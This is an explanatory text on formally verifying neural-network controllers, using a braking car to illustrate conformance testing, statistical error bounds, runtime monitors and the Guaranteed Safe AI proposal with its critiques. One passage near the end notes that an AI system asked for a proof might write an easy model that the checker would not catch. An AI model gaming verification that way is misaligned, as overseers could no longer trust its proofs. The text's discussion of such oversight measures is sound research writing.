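Suppose the car must still be at least 6.5 metres from the obstacle after half a second. With Euler's equations, a verifier reports a violation from d = 8 and v = 4, because the car ends up 6 metres away. Under the original differential equations, with the brake held at 4, the car travels only 1.37 metres and ends up 6.63 metres away. The counterexample is spurious. The error comes from the time step, so tightening the enclosure of v² would not remove it. If a replay instead misses a violation by no more than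 rounding error, it is sensible to change the controller or the limit, because a different machine might produce the violation.

A verdict of "unknown" or a timeout does not show whether the system is safe. For example, interval arithmetic on the whole rectangle gives an upper bound on the braking car's next speed of 3.8 with drag and 4 without it. Both exceed the limit of 3, so the verifier returns "unknown" both times, although the car with drag always meets the limit and the car without drag can break it.

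### What to try after "unknown"

Tightening the enclosure is the first thing to try, because it leaves the claim unchanged. It helps to know which approximation causes the most error. In the zonotope calculation for the car, the ReLU's strip could change v′ by 0.5 in either direction, while the enclosure of the square could change it by only 0.025, so tightening the latter would have achieved little.

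The next step is to split the region being verified. Pieces already proved stay proved, so only the rest need more work. If the number of pieces grows too quickly, usually because many variables are uncertain, the user can switch to an abstract domain that records more relationships between variables. A few pieces that are still unproved may also be small enough for an SMT solver.

Simplifying the model comes last because it can change what the proof is about. A simplification can safely add behaviour to the model but not remove it. For example, the user could replace the drag term with any loss of speed between 0.2 and 0.8, which covers every value the term can take. This makes the query linear, but the bound on v′ rises to 3.13 and the proof fails. Using a smaller starting region or fewer time steps is also legitimate, as long as the user reports the narrower claim.

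### What to report

Roy and colleagues observe that reports sometimes leave out the versions of ONNX and VNN-LIB, although a query's meaning depends on both. A reader who wants to judge or repeat a result also needs the following:

| What to state | Example for the braking car |
|---|---|
| Requirement, starting states and duration | v′ ≤ 3 for d from 8 to 10 and v from 2 to 4, after half a second |
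| Exact network file and format versions | A checksum of the file, with the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions |
| Original environment model | The two differential equations, with the brake held for half a second |
| Every conversion and its error bound | An Euler step with an error term, and a tangent below v² |
| Verifier, version, settings, hardware and time limit | Enough detail for someone else to repeat the run |
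| Arithmetic and margin | Real numbers in the proof; float32 changes v′ by less than 0.000001, and the margin is 0.14 |
| Answer for each part of the starting region | Which parts are proved, violated or undecided |
| Independent checks | The checker that accepted the proof, or the result of replaying the counterexample |

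## Check that the environment model is true of the world

The proof that v′ ≤ 3 assumes still air. A tailwind of 0.6 metres per second, too gentle to feel on the face, weakens the drag enough to break this bound. With the brake off, a car that starts at d = 10 and v = 3.33 is then travelling at just over 3 after half a second. The proof is correct, but only for a road without wind. Every model leaves something out, though the example's exaggerated drag makes this car unusually sensitive to wind.

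A proof covers the real system only if the model contains everything the real environment can do. No solver can check this, because a solver works only with the equations, so the evidence has to come from measurements.

### Conformance testing

A model conforms to a real system if it allows every step that the system can take, even if it doesn't predict the step exactly. For example, a model that says only that the next speed is between 0 and 3 conforms if the speed always falls in that range.

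In conformance testing, engineers run the real system, record each state, action and next state, and check whether the model allows that step. If the sensors are inexact, they check whether the model allows the step for some true values close enough to the readings. An SMT solver can do these checks, since each is an ordinary query with the recorded numbers filled in.

Comparing the model's predictions with measurements can reveal problems that a test of the requirement would miss. Suppose a test car starts at 2 metres per second with the brake off. The differential equation predicts a speed of 1.82 after half a second, but the measured speed is 1.98. The car passes a test of the requirement because its speed is far below the limit of 3. But the model's error is 0.16, which is more than the proof's margin of 0.14. A tailwind of 1.4 metres per second would explain the error, and with the same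 wind, a car that starts at 3.33 would still be travelling at about 3.16 after half a second, which is above the limit.

The user now has to enlarge the model. Adding an unknown error of up to 0.16 to the next speed would cover the measurement, but it would also raise the upper bound on v′ from 2.857 to 3.017, and the proof would fail. Either the network should brake earlier, or the guarantee holds only in calm weather.

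It makes sense to test the parts of the model the proof depends on most. The requirement v′ ≤ 3 would still hold if the brakes delivered only 40% of the network's braking command, but it would fail if drag were more than a third weaker than in the model. Measuring the drag is therefore more useful here than measuring the brakes, even though the property is about braking.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes falsification, a search for an input that makes a system violate its specification. Testers can also use this kind of search to look for a step the environment takes that the model does not allow. Finding none is encouraging, but it proves nothing about untried steps.

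### Error bounds from data

Statistics can extend the evidence to untried steps. Suppose engineers record n independent model errors under the conditions in which the car will drive, and use the largest as their error bound. They can then say that a new error exceeds the bound with probability at most ε, and their confidence in this statement is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

For 95% confidence, n has to be about 3/ε. With 3,000 recorded steps, the engineers can claim that at most one step in 1,000 exceeds the bound. An hour of driving has 7,200 half-second steps, so this rate would still allow about seven exceptions an hour. To claim that the chance of any exception in an hour is at most 1%, they would need about 2.2 million recorded steps, or 300 hours of driving.

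Successive steps are not independent, because the car is on the same road in the same wind. Engineers can therefore treat each one-hour drive as one sample and record its largest error. With 299 separate drives, they can claim with 95% confidence that at least 99% of such drives stay within the bound. If a verifier then proves the requirement for every error within the bound, they can claim with the same confidence that at least 99% of such drives meet the requirement.

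This guarantee is weaker than "proved" suggests, and it holds only while the conditions stay the same. For example, data from summer roads does not cover ice. Retraining the network can also invalidate the bound, because the car may then spend its time in states that were rare in the data. If someone can choose the conditions to cause a failure, the probabilities are of little use.

### How ModelPlex derives a monitor

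A runtime monitor checks the model while the system runs. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced ModelPlex in 2014 to derive such monitors from a proved model. A handwritten monitor might check something slightly different from what the proof assumes.

As Teuber and colleagues explain, the method treats what happened as a transition from old values to new ones, which it marks with a plus sign. The monitor has to decide whether the proved model has a run that leads from the old values to the new ones. For the half-second car and its control envelope from the section on many steps, this means that there is a u ≥ 0 with

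2.5v − d − 0.1v² ≤ u ≤ 2v − 0.1v²

d⁺ = d − 0.5v and v⁺ = v − 0.5u − 0.05v²

A monitor has no time to search for u, so the theorem prover eliminates it. The last equation gives u = 2v − 0.1v² − 2v⁺. Substituting this into the limits on u leaves

d⁺ = d − 0.5v

0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ v − 0.05v²

d⁺ ≥ 2v⁺

Only measured values remain, and a small processor can compare them in microseconds. The last line is the barrier certificate from the earlier proof. Because the prover derives these conditions by logical steps, the model certainly allows any transition that passes, and the safety proof covers it.

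These conditions would be useless on a real car. A car coasting at 4 metres per second slows to 3.33 under the differential equation, but the second line allows at most 3.2, so the monitor would raise a false alarm because of the error in Euler's method. Sensor noise would violate the equation in the first line at almost every step. The user therefore has to prove safety for a model that uses ranges instead of exact values, and the monitor derived from that model has the same ranges. Wider ranges cause fewer false alarms but make the proof harder.

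ModelPlex can also produce a monitor for the controller alone, like the cruise-control formula from the section on many steps, which always allows full braking. This monitor can reject an action before the car carries it out, whereas a monitor of the physics can only report what has already happened.

### Why detection needs a safe fallback

When the cruise controller proposes a forbidden action, the system can brake fully instead, and the proof still applies. An alarm about the physics is more serious, because the real car has done something the proof did not cover. The system then needs a fallback that keeps it safe without depending on the assumption that just failed. For example, if the alarm went off because the brakes are weak, braking harder may not be enough.

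The fallback also needs time and space. Suppose an emergency brake slows the car by 5 metres per second every second. At 4 metres per second, the car stops within 1.6 metres of braking. Detecting the fault can take half a second, and the car travels up to 2 metres in that time. The obstacle must therefore be at least 3.6 metres away when the fault begins, or 5.2 metres if a wet road halves the braking. The main controller has to keep that distance all the time, even if no fault ever occurs.

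Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simple baseline controller. The system looks two steps ahead, and the baseline controller takes over if the advanced controller would take the system outside the region from which the baseline controller can recover. This removes the need for a proof about the advanced controller's long-term behavior, but the baseline controller still needs one, and the two-step prediction still relies on a model.

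Some systems have no safe state to retreat to. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and nobody can take back a message that thousands of people have read.

### The proposal to verify advanced AI

Some researchers want to apply this kind of verification to AI systems far more capable than a braking controller. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes an arrangement with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model. These correspond to the environment model, the requirement and the verifier in the braking example, on a much larger scale. In Ammann's summary, the AI system's outputs would have to pass this verification before they could affect the world.

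Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they could provide. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect is near the bottom. Probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws rank higher still. Such a model can represent human behavior as nondeterminism, which means that it includes the actions a person might take but assigns them no probabilities. For example, the pilot in VerticalCAS may choose among up to three accelerations.

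The proposal can use several kinds of mathematics. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the thesis of a British research programme based on the idea, lists differential equations, Markov processes, Petri nets (diagrams of processes that run in parallel), probabilistic graphical models and hybrid automata. The programme is looking for a common language that can combine all of these and express uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, as the interval Markov decision process from the section on conversion does. A specification might limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. The proofs could be barrier functions, supermartingales, branch-and-bound results or SMT certificates, so the proposal could use most of the methods in the earlier sections.

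### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the programme with £59 million and plans to end it in late 2027. The original aim, in early 2024, was to use frontier AI in safety-critical industries with mathematical guarantees, and so build support for a rule that powerful AI may act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In April 2025 nine teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

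Since then ARIA has changed the plan twice. It first cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI systems to write models and proofs, and moved the £18 million to software tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that general AI systems were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire these abilities anyway.

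The second change matters more for environment models. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, will not go ahead. Existing projects will run to their scheduled end. ARIA is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Ammann has taken over as director, with Dalrymple as technical advisor.

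ARIA attributes this change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence. It does not say that physical environments proved too hard to model, but the programme has moved to the area where models are most accurate. Engineers designed a processor's instructions, so a formal description of them can be nearly exact, apart from hardware faults and physical side effects such as timing and heat. Ammann's thesis cites a precedent, the US defence research agency DARPA's HACMS programme, whose formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter.

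Physical systems remain a later goal. The thesis describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller that engineers would certify together. The braking car above needed the same combination. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists two active theoretical projects, one by Alessandro Abate on certifying AI agents in the world and one by Mirco Giacobbe on supermartingale certificates.

### Biology, people and the meaning of harm

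Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the physical part of the plan will fail where it matters most. One example is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults, but nobody proved that the craft would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed. One analysis that Dickson cites attributes only about 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect verification of the software would leave about 80% of the risk.

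Living things are hard to model accurately, and the first difficulty is getting the right equations. Dickson notes that one of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with the right equations, someone would have to measure the starting state, and a multi-year project to map a millionth of one human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues similarly in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, estimating that predicting the effects of arbitrary DNA would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

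The specification is difficult too, because a verifier needs a boundary as definite as v′ ≤ 3. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is a vague predicate, meaning it has no sharp boundary. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, so it is unclear whether a rule against misinformation should forbid it.

### Narrower claims and wider models

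Supporters reply that Dickson is attacking a larger claim than they make. One reader's comment on the essay points out that the earlier proposal Dickson criticises includes DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine has to compare each order with a list, which is mostly a software problem and needs no simulation of the human body.

Narrowing a claim makes a proof possible by leaving out some of the danger. The vancomycin controller from the section on many steps needs only a single-container model of the body to limit the concentration of one drug, but the proof does not cover allergic reactions. Similarly, a synthesiser that blocks every pathogen on its list may still make a new one, which is the case that worries people most about advanced AI.

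Martínez Suñé, who now works on the ARIA programme, rejects Dickson's suggestion that supporters promise a failure rate of zero. The specification can contain a probability, so the proof would establish an upper limit on the risk. This correction is fair, but the difficulty remains because the limit is only as reliable as the probabilities in the model.

Ammann's main reply is that a conservative world model, one that contains everything that can really happen, need not be exact, just as an enclosure of v² need not equal v². It also doesn't need a complete measurement of the starting state, since it can begin with a range, like the rectangle of distances and speeds. This is correct, and it answers the argument about brain maps for any property that holds across the whole range.

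However, the more behaviour a model allows, the less we can prove with it. An error of 0.16 was already too much for the car. People can behave in so many ways that a model allowing all of them may let us prove almost nothing. A commenter on Ammann's article asks how anyone would build a sound overapproximation of human psychology, and neither the article nor the thesis gives a method. The approach works best when the requirement holds whatever people do, as with a locked valve. It is less suited to requiring that a chatbot never manipulate its users, because that depends on what people do.

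Ammann also cites Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot. The hard part was modelling the soft rubber of the bat, and the engineers found that three extra springs in the simulation were good enough, in the sense that the robot usually wins. Ammann acknowledges that the simplification has no certified error bound and suggests a runtime monitor with a backup controller. Without a bound, a proof that relies on the springs could be false, just as the least-squares line for v² fitted the curve well but led to a false proof.

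The proof guarantees behaviour only within the model, so a monitor is needed to check whether the world still fits the model. An engineer who had proved v′ ≤ 3, for example, would still have every reason to install a wind gauge. Hatfield-Dodds objects that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The word "guarantee" understandably invites this reply, but the objection confuses what the proof establishes with what the monitor checks.

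Ammann argues that engineers can write a specification by marking the states that a particular system must avoid, such as an overloaded power line, without defining harm in general. This should work for a power grid, but it is hard to say what those states would be for an AI system that gives advice on any subject.

### Proofs are getting cheaper

Critics could once also argue that formal proofs take too much expert work. Even the simple vancomycin model needed a long proof. In 2024, Dickson doubted that advances in AI would help in time.

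The effort of proving is a much weaker objection than it was two years ago. In 2026, AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of major theorems, including the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis described in the section on logical theories. A system that can do this should be able to find barrier certificates and write long safety proofs. A small checker can confirm the results, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote them.

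The objection about models is as strong as before. A theorem about 3-SAT concerns objects that mathematicians have defined completely, so a checked proof settles it. An AI system could prove v′ ≤ 3 for the braking car in seconds, but the checker would accept the proof even if wind made the real car behave differently from the model.

AI can also suggest causes missing from a model, such as wind, or design the experiment most likely to expose an error. But it does not shorten a test that requires 300 hours of driving, although several cars can share those hours. A new danger is that an AI system asked to produce a proof might write a model that makes the proof easy, and the checker would not detect this. Ammann's thesis recognises that, as proofs become automatic, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and it calls for tools that help people examine them.

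### How large the verified environments are

The environments in published proofs are still small. The largest in the closed-loop competition has 12 state variables. The crosswind example that Daggitt and colleagues proved safe for an unlimited time has four: the wind speed, the car's position, its sideways velocity and the latest sensor reading. Someone would still have to take measurements to confirm that proof's assumptions about the wind and the sensor.

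| Environment | Size of the model | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Braking car | 2 state variables | Proof for any number of steps |
| Car in a crosswind | 4 state variables | Proof for any number of steps |
| Patient receiving vancomycin | 1 container, 1 drug | Proof for any number of doses |
| Quadrotor | 12 state variables | Proof for a fixed time |
| Simple cell | 2 billion atoms | Simulation of 20 minutes |
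| Human body | 36 trillion cells | No simulation at this level of detail |

The table shows that nobody has yet verified a controller against anything close to the larger environments. It does not prove that they are out of reach, because the rows use different units and a good abstraction can shrink a problem greatly, as the patient's single container shows.

The thesis sets out an eventual goal of covering airspace management, energy grids and the spread of epidemics. Writing a model for even one such field is a large project. According to ARIA, one of its teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains to build a library of models for that industry. Manganaris and colleagues describe robots starting to work beside people in homes and hospitals, with open-ended goals. Nobody has a list of the state variables for a home, let alone equations that connect them.
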